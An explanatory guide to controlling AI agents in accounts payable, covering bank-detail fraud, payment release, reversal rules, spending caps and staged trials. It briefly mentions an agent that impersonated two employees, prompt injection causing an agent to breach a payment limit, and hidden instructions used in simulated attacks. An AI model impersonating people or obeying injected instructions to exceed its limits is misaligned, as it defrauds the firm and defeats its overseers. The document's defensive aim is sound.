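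An incoming call doesn't count as a call-back, even if the voice is familiar. Criminals can now clone a voice live and answer questions as they talk, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*. They may also have a second person confirm the story. US prosecutors accuse three men of imitating chief executives on calls and then sending employees to lawyers who would vouch for the transaction. The gang allegedly played the lawyers too, and victims lost more than $129 million, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026).

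### A second approver and a waiting period

A second approver makes it harder for one careless or dishonest employee to redirect payments. AFP found that 94% of organisations require senior approval for transactions above a certain amount. A change to bank details has no amount, so this kind of rule never applies to it, even if the next payment will be $500,000. The software should require a second approval for every change.

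The approver needs evidence that doesn't come only from the first person. A useful approval screen would show the old and new accounts, how the request arrived, who made the call-back and which number they used. It should also show the payments due in the next few weeks, so the approver can see how much money is at risk.

Senior approvers can also be deceived. At Fideuram, an Italian private bank, criminals contacted the chair, first with a message in the name of the parent company's chief executive and then with a call in a lawyer's cloned voice. He told the finance department to make the transfers, and the bank sent €95 million, according to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*. Finance staff who checked whether the instruction came from the chair would have found that it did, so they also needed the authority to question the transaction itself.

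A waiting period gives people time to discover a false request. For example, a firm might accept a new account on the 1st but send no payments to it until the 11th. AFP advises firms to set standard payment times and look closely at urgent payments, because more time can help prevent fraud.

The firm should use the ten-day wait to notify a second contact at the supplier, preferably by post or phone, because a criminal with access to the supplier's mailbox can delete an email. The software should also enforce the wait. In the hijacked mailbox case, treasury staff meant to confirm the new account, but the change took effect before they did.

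The wait will sometimes delay payments to honest suppliers, particularly if they have closed their old accounts. A manager will then want to make an exception, but fraudsters will also claim that their cases are urgent. The firm can allow exceptions if someone has completed the call-back and a second person agrees. The wait can't replace the call, because a criminal who knows the rule can send his request two weeks earlier.

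### What bank name-matching can establish

Banks in the UK and EU can check whether the name a payer enters matches the name on the receiving account. The UK service is called Confirmation of Payee. The EU equivalent, Verification of Payee, covers euro transfers, and euro-area banks have had to offer it since October 2025.

| Result | Possible explanation | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
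| Match | The account is in the supplier's name | Make the call-back anyway |
| Close match | The firm made a spelling mistake, or a similarly named company owns the account | Compare the name with the contract |
| No match | The supplier uses a trading name, or the account belongs to a fraudster | Hold the change until the supplier explains it by phone |
| No answer | The receiving bank or account is outside the service | Treat the account as unchecked |

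The check would probably have exposed the Marlow fraud if the criminal had used an account in another person's name. But he could have prepared an explanation, such as "payments now go to our parent company", and a clerk who accepted it would have overridden the warning. He could also have registered a company with almost the same name and opened an account for it. A match confirms the name on an account, but not that the supplier asked for the change.

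EU rules let businesses opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, as most AP departments do. A firm that opts out should run the check when it adds or changes an account, if its bank or another provider offers this. Checking then is also better than checking at payment, because a "no match" reaches the person examining the request before the supplier's bills are due. Neither service covers accounts in the United States, so a firm that pays suppliers there needs another way to confirm who owns an account.

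### What AI can usefully do

AI can do much of the preparation without permission to edit the supplier file. When a firm takes on a new supplier, a model can request the tax form, registration certificate and bank letter, and extract the names and numbers from each. It can show the clerk that the certificate gives "Marlow Machines Ltd" while the bank letter gives "Marlow Machinery Trading". Fixed rules can catch exact matches, such as a new account number that already belongs to another supplier or to an employee.

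A model is also useful for finding warning signs that are hard to put into a rule, such as a supplier's letter that differs from its earlier ones, or two supplier records with different names that describe the same business. A rule can catch simpler signs, such as a change of bank details shortly before a large payment, or a request to change the phone number at the same time as the bank details.

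Firms should use these flags as an extra check and still call back every supplier whose bank details are to be changed. Suppose that two of a firm's 360 bank-change requests a year are fraudulent, and that a model flags 90% of the fraudulent requests and 10% of the honest ones. It will raise about 36 false alarms a year and about two true ones. Clerks who find that 19 flags in 20 are harmless may stop taking them seriously. If the firm calls only the suppliers whose requests the model flagged, it will save less than $1,800 a year in calls but miss a fraud about once every five years, at an average cost of $123,000.

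AFP found that only 17% of organisations use AI against payments fraud. Others said they don't use it because the technology is immature, it costs too much, or they rely on their existing controls or banks. Users reported better detection and efficiency, but the survey doesn't include the share of fraud caught.

Adding a supplier or changing its bank account should stay at level 2, with a second approver, however small the supplier is. The one action the system can safely take alone is to put a supplier's payments on hold when a bank-change request arrives. A clerk can lift the hold after the call-back. Someone could send false requests to delay a supplier's money, so a manager must review any hold that lasts beyond a set time. The payments should stay on hold until the manager decides.

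## Releasing payments

Once a supplier's bank details are verified, someone has to choose which invoices to pay, group them into a batch and release the batch to the bank. The first two steps only change a list, which staff can correct. After release, getting money back depends on the payment method and often on whether the supplier or its bank cooperates.

### Choosing, building and releasing

Choosing which invoices to pay is mostly a question of timing. If a supplier takes 2% off an $8,000 bill for payment within ten days, paying early saves $160, but a firm that takes every discount may run short of cash on payday. Coupa sells an agent that tags invoices whose discounts are still available and leaves the choice to the AP team (Coupa, 2026).

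Building a payment batch means setting each payment's recipient, amount, date and funding account. The consultancy Sikich describes payment software that can delete many payments from a batch at once or change the account that funds them. An AI agent with access to these functions could mistakenly fund the batch from the payroll account. The batch total would stay the same, so whoever releases the batch needs to see the funding account as well as the amount.

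NetSuite, Oracle's business software, doesn't submit a payment batch for processing until someone approves it, according to Oracle's *Approving Payment Batches*. Oracle's *Setting Up Vendor Payment Approval Routing* describes an optional further approval, which a firm can switch off so that approved batches go out immediately. If the firm does this and gives an AI agent the batch approver's role, the agent's approval releases the money.

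### The 2,395 payments Coupa's agent prepared

In August 2026 Coupa announced that its agent had "autonomously" run 14 payment batches in five weeks, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. Coupa didn't say who released the money. PYMNTS noted that a person or a separate system does that. The separate system might be a program that approves every batch below a set total.

In another announcement eleven days later, Coupa (2026) attributed all 2,395 payments to one customer, Depot Connect International, which had copied and customised the agent. Coupa says the agent saved 42 hours of analysts' work, or about a minute per payment. If the person releasing the batches had spent a minute checking each payment, that would have taken about 40 hours, nearly all of the time saved.

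The average batch held 171 payments worth $1.4 million in total, so someone with half an hour to review it before release could spend only about ten seconds on each payment. Fixed rules should pick out the unusual payments for a closer look, because a model that built the batch wrongly may also describe it wrongly.

Coupa also says an unnamed company saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week for about $27 in AI credits, but Coupa published no error rate. The average payment in the batches was about $8,400, so one sent by mistake and never recovered would cost about four times the week's saving.

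### Payments that leave without a person

Some products send payments without a person triggering each one, though in most of them a person has approved the bill first. For Ramp's automatic card payments, the software creates a virtual card with a limit equal to the invoice amount. A virtual card is a card number made for one purpose. On the due date the software enters the card details on the supplier's website, and it later matches the charge to the bill. Ramp can also turn draft invoices into bills automatically, but those bills still go to the firm's usual approvers.

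Visa, BILL and Billtrust, a company that collects payments for suppliers, have announced a live pilot of a similar arrangement. BILL's agent pays invoices by card on suppliers' websites, using a digital substitute for the buyer's card details. The companies say that controls tie each payment to the buyer's approved instruction and a specific invoice. Smith, in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, describes this as payment "without the need for human authentication". The agent enters the payment details and handles the website's check that the user is human, after the decision to pay has been made.

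In other products, it is less clear what a person approves. Melio says its agents log in to suppliers' billing systems to pay bills and have made more than 30,000 payments, but its announcement doesn't specify who approves each one. According to The Paypers' *Payouts.com launches Digital Employee AI*, Payouts.com's agents work within spending limits and ask for help when a decision falls outside them, and its rules can require several people to sign off on large wires.

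The broadest claims come from Meow, a US financial technology company that offers business accounts through partner banks. Meow's *What Is an MCP Server for Business Banking* (2026) lists three levels of permission. An agent at the lowest level can only read balances and transactions. At the next level it prepares payments for the account holder to approve, and at the highest it sends payments itself within spending limits. Meow's *Which Business Finance Platforms Let an AI Agent Pay Invoices Automatically* adds that the highest level covers bank transfers, wires and foreign-currency payments, and that customers have to opt in. The Paypers' *Meow Technologies rolls out agentic banking platform for AI agents* reports that agents can't move money alone unless the customer changes the default settings.

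Meow's pages conflict, however. *Is 'Agentic Banking' Just a Buzzword?* claims that customers already run accounts payable through Claude. But *Can an AI Agent Run Invoice Payments Without Per-Transaction Approval?*, from September 2026, says Meow's public materials "do not confirm" a feature that lets an outside AI agent approve and pay arbitrary invoices without human sign-off. It also describes Meow's invoice tools as tools for billing customers. A buyer should ask for a demonstration, including what happens when the agent tries to exceed its limit.

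The September page makes a useful distinction between approving a transaction and approving a policy. Its example of a policy is to pay one approved supplier $2,000 by bank transfer on the first business day of each month until the end of the year. If a finance manager approves this in January, the firm has committed at most $24,000 to a known account. A policy of paying any invoice the agent classifies as valid has no spending limit. The first policy also doesn't need a language model, because any bank can schedule a fixed monthly payment.

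### What a firm can undo

US firms mostly pay suppliers by cheque, card, ACH or wire. ACH is the network for ordinary bank transfers, which banks process in batches, while a wire is a single transfer that usually arrives the same day. Instant payments arrive within seconds at any hour.

| Method | Before the payment completes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | The firm tells its bank to stop the cheque | The firm asks the supplier for a refund |
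| Virtual card | The firm cancels the card | The firm can dispute some charges, such as duplicates, through the card issuer |
| ACH | The firm asks its bank to pull the payment from the file | The firm can try a reversal for certain errors within five banking days |
| Wire | The firm can cancel until its bank accepts the order | The firm needs the banks' cooperation |
| Instant payment | There is almost no time to act | The firm's bank can only ask for the money back |

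ACH has the most detailed rules, which are set by Nacha, the association that governs the network. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) says that a firm can reverse a payment only for specific errors, including a duplicate payment or a wrong amount. Nacha's *End User Briefing Reversals* (2021) rules out reversals for any other reason. A firm that paid the right amount to the right supplier and then found the goods faulty would therefore have to settle the matter with the supplier.

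Suppose an agent pays an $8,400 bill twice and the second payment settles on a Monday. The reversal has to reach the supplier's bank within five banking days, or by the following Monday if there is no bank holiday. A firm that reconciles its bank account daily would probably find the duplicate in time, but one that reconciles only at month-end may find it weeks too late. If the error is a wrong amount, the firm has to reverse the whole payment and send a corrected payment with the reversal.

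Meeting the deadline doesn't guarantee a refund. The supplier's bank doesn't have to process the reversal and can return it if the account holds too little money. The Clearing House (2021), which runs payment systems for banks, answered a question about a firm whose reversal of a duplicate payment was returned for insufficient funds. It said the firm could try again if the new attempt also arrived within the five days.

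After that, the firm's bank can still request a return. Nacha now allows such requests for any reason, according to its *Risk Management Topics*, but the supplier's bank can refuse. That bank has had to reply within ten banking days since April 2025, a start date given in Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024). The firm may therefore wait two weeks to learn that its request was refused.

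State law sets the basic rules for cancelling wires, and the states use much the same text. The Illinois General Assembly's version, *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, lets a firm cancel a payment order if the bank has a reasonable chance to act before accepting it. Once the bank accepts the order, it has to agree to the cancellation, unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without its agreement. The Federal Reserve treats completed payments as final on both its wire system, Fedwire, and its instant payment system, FedNow.

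Attempting a late cancellation can also cost the firm money, since the text in Justia's *2018 New Mexico Statutes* (2018) covers the bank's resulting expenses, including reasonable legal fees, even if the attempt fails. The person who notices the error also needs the right credentials. According to the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, the wording in force in New York until June 2026 required a cancellation to pass any agreed security check unless the bank waived it. If only the treasurer has the security device and she is on a flight, the firm may lose the few hours in which it could have stopped the wire.

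Given these differences, a firm that lets an agent release small payments could restrict it to virtual cards and ACH, and leave the fastest methods, wires and instant payments, to people. Many suppliers refuse large card payments because of the fee for accepting them, so in practice the agent would often use ACH.

### Who bears the loss

When a firm authorises a payment by mistake, it usually bears the loss until the recipient returns the money, because its bank followed the firm's instructions. An honest supplier will normally send a refund or deduct the overpayment from its next bill, so most duplicate payments only take some time to fix and tie up cash temporarily. The firm can sue a supplier that refuses, but it will recover little if the supplier is insolvent.

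US law generally treats a payment order as the customer's own if it passed a reasonable security procedure that the customer and the bank had agreed on, and this rule is likely to cover payments made by an agent. An agent with valid credentials will pass that procedure even if it has misread the invoice. Meow says its highest permission level is for customers who are prepared to "accept the associated risks of unsupervised execution". A firm might have a claim against the agent's vendor, depending on the contract, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability.

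The law may change. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues argue in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that existing financial laws assume that people decide on transactions and may not suit payments by AI agents. Insurance is starting to appear. According to PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance*, a start-up called AIUC covers losses from AI agents' failures, including erroneous transactions. It first asks for documented controls, so a firm that has no limits on its agent may not be able to buy the insurance.

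### Two errors that people approved at Citibank

Payments can still go wrong when a person releases them. In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

To make the interest payment, staff had to enter the loan's full principal in the software and direct it to an internal account. A contractor in India entered the transaction, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in the United States gave the final approval. These checks added little because all three people believed that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, when the software required three fields. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount, and everyone expected the interest to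 leave.

Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed them that amount anyway. A trial judge agreed with them in February 2021. An appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022, partly because the loan wasn't yet due, and cleared the way for Citibank to recover the rest. An ordinary firm could face a smaller version of this dispute if it accidentally pays a bill it meant to contest. The supplier will say it was owed the money, and the firm will have lost its bargaining position.

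The second error was much larger but did less harm. In April 2024, Citibank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported the following year. An employee used a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field already contained 15 zeros, and didn't delete them. A second employee, assigned to check the transaction, approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances about 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank, because the credit was an entry in its own records.

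Simple fixed rules could have stopped both errors. One could have compared the cash leaving the bank with the interest due to Revlon's lenders, and another could have rejected any credit larger than the bank's total assets. Human reviewers can get tired or assume that a colleague has already checked. Fixed rules avoid these problems, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

The design of the approval screen also matters. U.S. Bank's *Approve Batch*, a demonstration page for business customers, lets them open a batch and view its transactions, but it also shows the hint "Click Select All, then click Approve." The hint is there to guide people through the demonstration, but a busy supervisor could routinely approve real payments the same way, without reviewing the transactions. The release screen should at least show the total that will leave the bank beside the total of the approved invoices,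 and block the release if they differ.

### Limits the model can't change

A firm could write "never pay more than $2,000" in an agent's instructions, and the model would probably comply most of the time. But it could misread a currency or lose track of the instruction during a long task, and a prompt injection could cause it to make an exception. If the bank or payment system rejects every payment above $2,000, a larger payment won't go through even if the agent attempts it.

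Agents sometimes act outside the job they were given, as Andon Labs' café agent did in 2026 when it impersonated two employees. An email system that put the agent's own name on every message would have made the impersonation much harder. The equivalent in payments is a login that lets the agent do only what its job requires.

| Limit set at the bank or payment system | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
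|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for building and releasing | The agent that built a batch also releasing it | A person releases the batch unread |
| List of approved payees | Payment to an unknown account | The firm pays a real supplier twice |
| Cap per payment and per day | A large loss before anyone notices | Many errors below the cap |
| Delay before sending | An error becoming final at once | Nobody looks during the delay |
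| Instant revocation | Further payments after someone finds a fault | Earlier payments have already gone |

Payment companies already sell several of these controls. Visa's virtual cards let businesses in some countries restrict each transaction by amount, type of merchant, location and time. Meow gives each agent its own key, which the customer can cancel immediately without affecting other agents. PYMNTS lists transaction caps and instant revocation among the essential safeguards for finance teams that use agents.

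An agent must not be able to change the limits set on it. Meow advised in September that an agent should not be able to add a bank account, change a payee or raise its own limit. The approved payee list at the bank should therefore not update automatically from the supplier master file. If it does, a criminal who gets false details into the file will have them approved at the bank as well.

A delay works best before the bank has accepted the payment, because the firm can still cancel without anyone's permission. If the agent dates each payment for the next business day, a supervisor can review the list the afternoon before and remove whatever seems wrong. The firm loses a day, which rarely matters for a bill with 30 days to run.

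Some companies add a "guardian agent", a second AI system that monitors the first and blocks unusual actions. It might detect behavior that no rule covers, such as a procurement agent suddenly opening payroll records. But it may also miss the same problems as the first agent, so it should supplement the bank's limits.

If the bank's confirmation is slow, an agent may treat the payment as failed and send it again. Both payments would go to an approved payee and fall below the cap, so those controls would not stop the duplicate. The payment system should give each invoice one reference and refuse a second payment with the same reference until a person has checked the first.

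### Working out a cap

Suppose a firm lets an agent release payments of up to $2,000 each and $20,000 a day in total. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the agent can send at most $60,000 in that time. The firm can calculate this limit without the agent's error rate, which buyers rarely have.

The daily cap provides most of the protection. With only the $2,000 per-payment limit, a faulty agent that sent 400 payments a day could lose $800,000 a day. A cap per supplier also helps, because without one the agent could split a $9,000 bill into five payments, each below the limit.

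The amount at risk can depend on how the cap is defined. A fault that runs from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday touches four calendar days, so a cap that resets at midnight would allow $80,000 in payments. A cap on any 24-hour period would keep the total at $60,000. If the firm runs two agents with separate caps, a fault in a model they share could cost $120,000, so the bank should also cap the account as a whole. Alternatively, the firm could give the agents an account with no overdraft that a person tops up with $20,000 each morning.

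The firm can set the cap by dividing the loss it could survive by the number of days it might take to notice it. A firm that could bear a $30,000 loss and would notice within three days should set the cap at $10,000 a day. If it began reconciling its bank account every day and reliably noticed within one, it could raise the cap to $30,000 with the same worst case. The firm may recover some of the money, but it shouldn't count on that when setting the cap.

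Low caps limit how much money an agent can release, even if they let it handle many small bills. Coupa's agent prepared $20.1 million of payments over five weeks. Under a cap of $20,000 a day, it could have released at most $500,000 in those 25 working days, or about 2.5% of the total, leaving people to release the rest. This division is reasonable because a person with a few hundred large payments to release has time to open the invoices, and a missed $90 phone bill does little harm. PYMNTS describes a similar split, in which routine supplier payments go through automatically and people review payments that are large or involve unusual countries.

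The agent should also lose its authority to release payments as soon as something looks wrong, before anyone has worked out the cause. Any member of the finance team should be able to revoke its access at any hour, but only a senior manager who doesn't run the agent should be able to restore it. A false alarm delays some small bills by a day, but if staff have to ask permission to stop the agent, the three days assumed in the cap could easily become four.

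## Testing a system before removing a human step

A firm needs a trial to find out whether an agent is accurate enough to work without a clerk, because a payment cap only limits how much a faulty agent can lose. The trial should compare the agent with the people who do the work now, since they make mistakes too.

### The case for fewer human steps

*Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?* (Scheer, 2026), a presentation for the AP training body IOFM, puts invoice accuracy at 82% without automation and at least 96% with it. Scheer reports that the average time from receiving an invoice to approving its payment falls from nine days to two or three. He calls these figures "directional", so they are rough. Delay still costs money, because a firm that takes nine days to approve a bill has one day left to earn a discount for payment within ten.

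Fixed checks also don't get tired. A simple one could have blocked the payment that three people approved at Citibank.

Forrester reported in 2026 that AI now completes certain AP tasks end to end with little human involvement, and that invoice capture runs unattended at many organisations. Agents also propose fixes for exceptions based on how staff resolved earlier ones, and send only the ambiguous cases to a person. A year earlier, Ardent Partners judged in *Accounts Payable Metrics That Matter in 2025* that a fully AI-driven AP department "is years away". Both can be right, because Forrester describes individual tasks and rates fraud detection as less mature than the rest.

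A system that beats the clerks may still do much better with a clerk's help. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) tested an invoice-reading system on 100 documents. The automated version got every required field right on 92.5% of them, and adding human review raised this to 98.5%. Removing the reviewers would have increased the share of faulty documents from 1.5% to 7.5%. The sample is small, and Gosmar heads AI at the system's vendor, Tesisquare.

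Automation rates don't show whether a human step can be safely removed either. SAP's *Redefining accounts payable* says that Deutsche Telekom processes more than 92% of its invoices without manual handling and pays 96% on time, but neither figure shows how many invoices were correct. Gosmar and Zenezini report a 97% automation rate, but this counts all documents that stayed in the AI system, including any that a person corrected there.

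Removing a person is justified only if the firm has measured its staff's errors on the same kind of item and the system's errors would cost no more than the current arrangement, after counting the time saved. Fixed rules also need to cover what the person used to catch, and someone has to be likely to notice a fault early enough to undo it. Invoice capture can often meet these conditions because later checks remain, but payment release usually can't because the money may be gone before anyone notices.

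### Measuring the staff's own error rate

APQC's *Metric of the Month* (2025) recommends tracking the percentage of supplier payments that are correct the first time. Counting payments that were corrected later can make a process look more accurate than it is, because staff may fix their mistakes quietly. Managers without such measures tend to overrate their teams. According to Scheer, 70% of AP leaders believe their department performs above average, and those who track the fewest measures are the most confident.

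To measure the error rate, an internal auditor can have two accountants each redo the same random sample of finished items from the source documents, without seeing what the clerk entered, and then settle any disagreements. The ledger can't serve as the answer key, because a system that had learned the clerks' mistakes would appear correct.

The firm should also record the type and cost of each error. A system that makes half as many errors is no improvement if each one costs three times as much.

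### From past invoices to live ones

The first trial uses past invoices. The system should receive only the information that was available at the time, and its stored history should stop before the sample begins, or it may look up the answers. The firm should again set the confidence threshold on invoices outside the sample.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds two strict rules. The system passes only if its reliability clears the target after allowing for chance, so an average just above the target isn't enough. If it fails, the firm can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases. In the paper's example of auditing medical records, two models were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But the second model's confidence scores were better at picking out its mistakes, so to reach a combined reliability of 76%, people had to review only 29.6% of its cases,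 compared with 39.2% of the first model's.

The next step is shadow mode, in which the system processes live invoices alongside staff but none of its output takes effect. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls this the most important discipline in a rollout because it reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems and corrections that employees make but don't record. For example, a clerk may always phone one supplier about its freight charges, even though the call isn't in any written procedure. Staff shouldn't see the system's answers at this stage, because those answers could influence their own.

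Next, the system proposes entries, and clerks review them and decide what to post. The firm can now see how staff use the proposals, but the share that clerks change understates the system's error rate because they will accept some wrong proposals. A second accountant should redo a sample without seeing the proposals, and the firm can plant errors to measure how many the clerks catch.

The system should not commit anything until after this, and it should start with a narrow class defined by a fixed rule, such as bills below $250 from suppliers with at least 12 earlier bills. These commits are also the first test for faults in the commit step, such as a bill that posts twice because the first confirmation arrived late.

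The firm can widen the class by value or by supplier, but it should change only one at a time and test each addition. If it raises the limit to $1,000 and admits new suppliers in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in errors.

More evidence can justify more automation even if the system stays the same. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one AI component answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. They used experts' verdicts on trial answers to set the score an answer needed to be released without review. As they collected more verdicts, the share of answers released this way rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, and about 1.20% of those were wrong, well below the 5% error limit. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released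 at most 1.30% of answers. A low automation rate may therefore mean that the system is weak, or only that the firm hasn't checked enough of the system's work.

### How many items to check

If a system gets 1% of items wrong, the chance that 300 independent items are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A firm that finds no errors in 300 items can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. For n items with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

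By the same rule, 3,000 clean items support an error rate below 0.1%. That still allows three wrong payments in a month with 3,000 payments, as in the earlier loss estimate.

Finding a few errors doesn't rule out a low rate, but the firm then needs a larger sample.

| Errors found | Items needed to support a rate below 1% | Items needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
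| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 780 | 7,800 |

The smallest sample isn't always the best choice. A system with a true error rate of 0.2% has only about a 55% chance of getting 300 items in a row right, so a firm that demands a perfect score will often reject a good system. If the firm checks 780 items and allows three errors, the same system passes about 93% of the time. The firm needs to check more items when the true rate is closer to the limit. Cho and Sun show that halving the gap requires roughly four times as many expert checks.

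The firm must set the sample size and the number of allowed errors before testing starts. If it keeps drawing new samples of 300 until one has no errors, a system that gets 1% of items wrong has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If a system reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always incorrectly, 3,000 correctly read invoices from 40 suppliers count as only 40 observations, and the system could still fail on about 7% of other suppliers. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by customer or account when cases come in groups. Ten runs of the same invoice also don't count as ten items.

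Combining upper limits on error rates can make a system look worse than it is. Suppose a firm checks 300 bills of each of five equally common types and finds no errors. The upper limit on the error rate is 1% for each type, but 0.2% for all 1,500 bills together. Averaging the five separate limits would give 1%, which is five times too high. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

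A trial of this size is affordable. If an accountant costs $30 an hour and needs two minutes to check each item, checking 300 items costs $300 and checking 3,000 costs $3,000.

### Rare, large and hostile cases

A random sample contains few rare items. If credit notes make up 2% of the queue, a sample of 300 will include about six. Even if the system handles all six correctly, it could still be wrong on up to 39% of credit notes. The firm should test them separately, using a few hundred from earlier years, or keep sending them to people.

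Large payments are harder to test because most firms don't make enough of them. A firm with 30 payments a month above $100,000 would need more than eight years to collect 3,000. A good record on $90 phone bills doesn't justify releasing large payments automatically, because large purchases often involve unusual contracts and staged deliveries. Because an overall error rate counts large and small mistakes equally, Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe losses.

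An error rate measured on honest invoices is little evidence of how well a system resists fraud, so Emett and colleagues recommend simulated attacks in their guidance for COSO. A tester could send forged invoices, false bank-change requests and hidden instructions to a copy of the system, and check every record and payment. One successful attack should stop the rollout, however many ordinary invoices the system processed correctly. If every attack fails, the firm has learned only that those attacks fail, so it still needs to restrict what the system can change. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid altogether.

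### What to monitor after people step back

No single measure is enough, because each one misses some kinds of error.

| Measure | What a rise may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a daily random sample | The system has become less accurate | Rare and very large items |
| Reversals of posted entries | More entries are wrong | Errors that nobody notices |
| Overrides of proposals | The proposals are worse, or a new clerk codes differently | Wrong proposals that clerks accept |
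| Exceptions and time to clear them | A supplier has changed its layout, or the checks catch more | Wrong items that pass the checks |
| Supplier complaints | The firm is paying late or too little | Overpayments |
| Errors by value | Mistakes are moving to larger bills | Kinds of large bill that seldom occur |

The exception rate is especially easy to misread. ProcureDesk's *Agentic AI in Accounts Payable* advises firms to measure it during a pilot and to expand automation only where the controls worked. But Scheer says the rate can rise from 8% to between 12% and 18% after automation. Stricter matching may flag differences that clerks used to let pass, or the software may find mismatches they missed. A lower rate isn't necessarily an improvement, since looser rules also produce fewer exceptions.

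The daily sample is the most direct measure. Suppose an accountant checks ten automatically posted bills a day, and the firm suspends automatic posting if two of any 100 consecutive checks find an error. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the accountant will find the second error after about four working days on average. If the rate is 0.3%, a set of 100 checks will still find at least two errors about 4% of the time, so there will be occasional false alarms.

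### When authority returns to people

Emett and colleagues want firms to agree in advance on what will trigger a rollback. In one of their examples, a forecasting model is retrained or rolled back after missing its tolerance in two consecutive periods. Waiting two periods is too slow for a system that posts entries every day. Automatic posting should stop at once after an error above a set value, a test fraud that gets through, or an unexplained jump in the number of items passing without review. It should also stop if staff are too busy to do the daily checks, because without them the firm no longer knows the error rate.

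A model update should return the task to level 2 even if nothing has gone wrong. The earlier results come from the old version, and Cho and Sun's statistical guarantee applies only if the AI components don't change. The same applies to a new prompt, a different threshold or a move to another accounting system. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates and, if possible, let the firm keep the old version while it tests the new one.

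Some systems change without a formal update. In Gosmar and Zenezini's system, a reviewer's correction rewrites the model's instructions, and the system applies the new instructions to similar documents already in the queue. This can fix a repeated error quickly, but it could spread a mistaken correction just as fast. A firm that uses such a system should collect the changes and test them in batches before releasing them.

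A retest can start with invoices whose correct answers accountants have already confirmed, which takes almost no staff time. The firm should then run both versions on fresh invoices, since the vendor may have used the old ones to improve the model. An accountant can tell whether the new version is worse by examining only the invoices on which the two disagree. This comparison misses errors that both versions make, so the firm still needs to fully check a random sample to estimate the new error rate. Emett and colleagues describe an expense-monitoring model that returns to use only after such a comparison and sign-off from both the control's owner and the reviewers.

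### A pilot from start to decision

In this invented example, a firm wants its system to code and post bills below $250 from familiar suppliers. About 1,200 of its 5,000 monthly bills qualify. In January, before any testing, the controller writes down three possible outcomes:

- Extend the pilot if the 95% upper limit on the error rate is below 1%.
- Hold it at level 2 if the limit is higher but the errors have a cause that the firm can exclude.
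- Withdraw the system if the errors have no common cause or it does worse than the clerks.

The table counts only bills that scored above the confidence threshold, except in the first row.

| Stage | Bills checked | Errors | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: clerks' past work | 600 | 15 | 3.8% |
| February: system on past bills | 500 | 2 | 1.3% |
| March: shadow mode | 840 | 3 | 0.9% |
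| April: system proposes | 800 | 2 | 0.8% |
| May and June: system posts, daily sample | 400 | 1 | 1.2% |

The clerks had miscoded 2.5% of the bills, so the argument that people also make mistakes has some merit here. February's result is good enough for shadow mode, which carries no risk, but not for automatic posting.

The March results pass the 1% test, but two of the three errors involve a phone company that has started adding handsets to its monthly bills. The controller excludes that supplier and requires a new test, using April's results, because she has changed the rules after seeing March's. The clerks accepted both of the wrong codes in April, and only the second accountant's check found them.

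The system starts posting in May. The upper limit on the error rate for May and June is 1.2% because the sample is smaller, but the controller can combine it with the earlier sample because the rules and the model haven't changed since April. Together, the samples have three errors in 1,200 bills, which gives an upper limit of about 0.65%.

The saving is small so far. Assuming a clerk took 45 seconds to review each proposal, posting about 840 bills automatically saves 10.5 hours a month, but the daily checks take nearly seven. At $30 an hour, the firm saves about $115 a month, and bills are posted faster. The AP manager therefore asks to raise the limit to $1,000.

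On 1 July, before the controller has decided, the vendor updates its model. The clerks take over posting again that morning. The firm runs the new version on the 1,200 bills with confirmed answers. The new version corrects two of the three old errors but makes 14 new ones. Its 15 errors give an error rate of 1.25%, with an upper limit of about 1.9%. Twelve of the new errors are software subscriptions put in Office Supplies.

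The new version still appears to make fewer errors than the clerks did, and the AP manager argues that this should be enough. The controller decides to wait because the system fails the 1% test she set in January. Most of the errors have a cause she can exclude, so she sends all software subscriptions to a clerk. She keeps the system at level 2 for July and has an accountant check 800 new bills. If that sample contains no more than three errors, automatic posting can resume for bills below $250. Bills between $250 and $1,000 will need their own trial. If the sample fails and the errors are spread across unrelated suppliers, she will withdraw the system.
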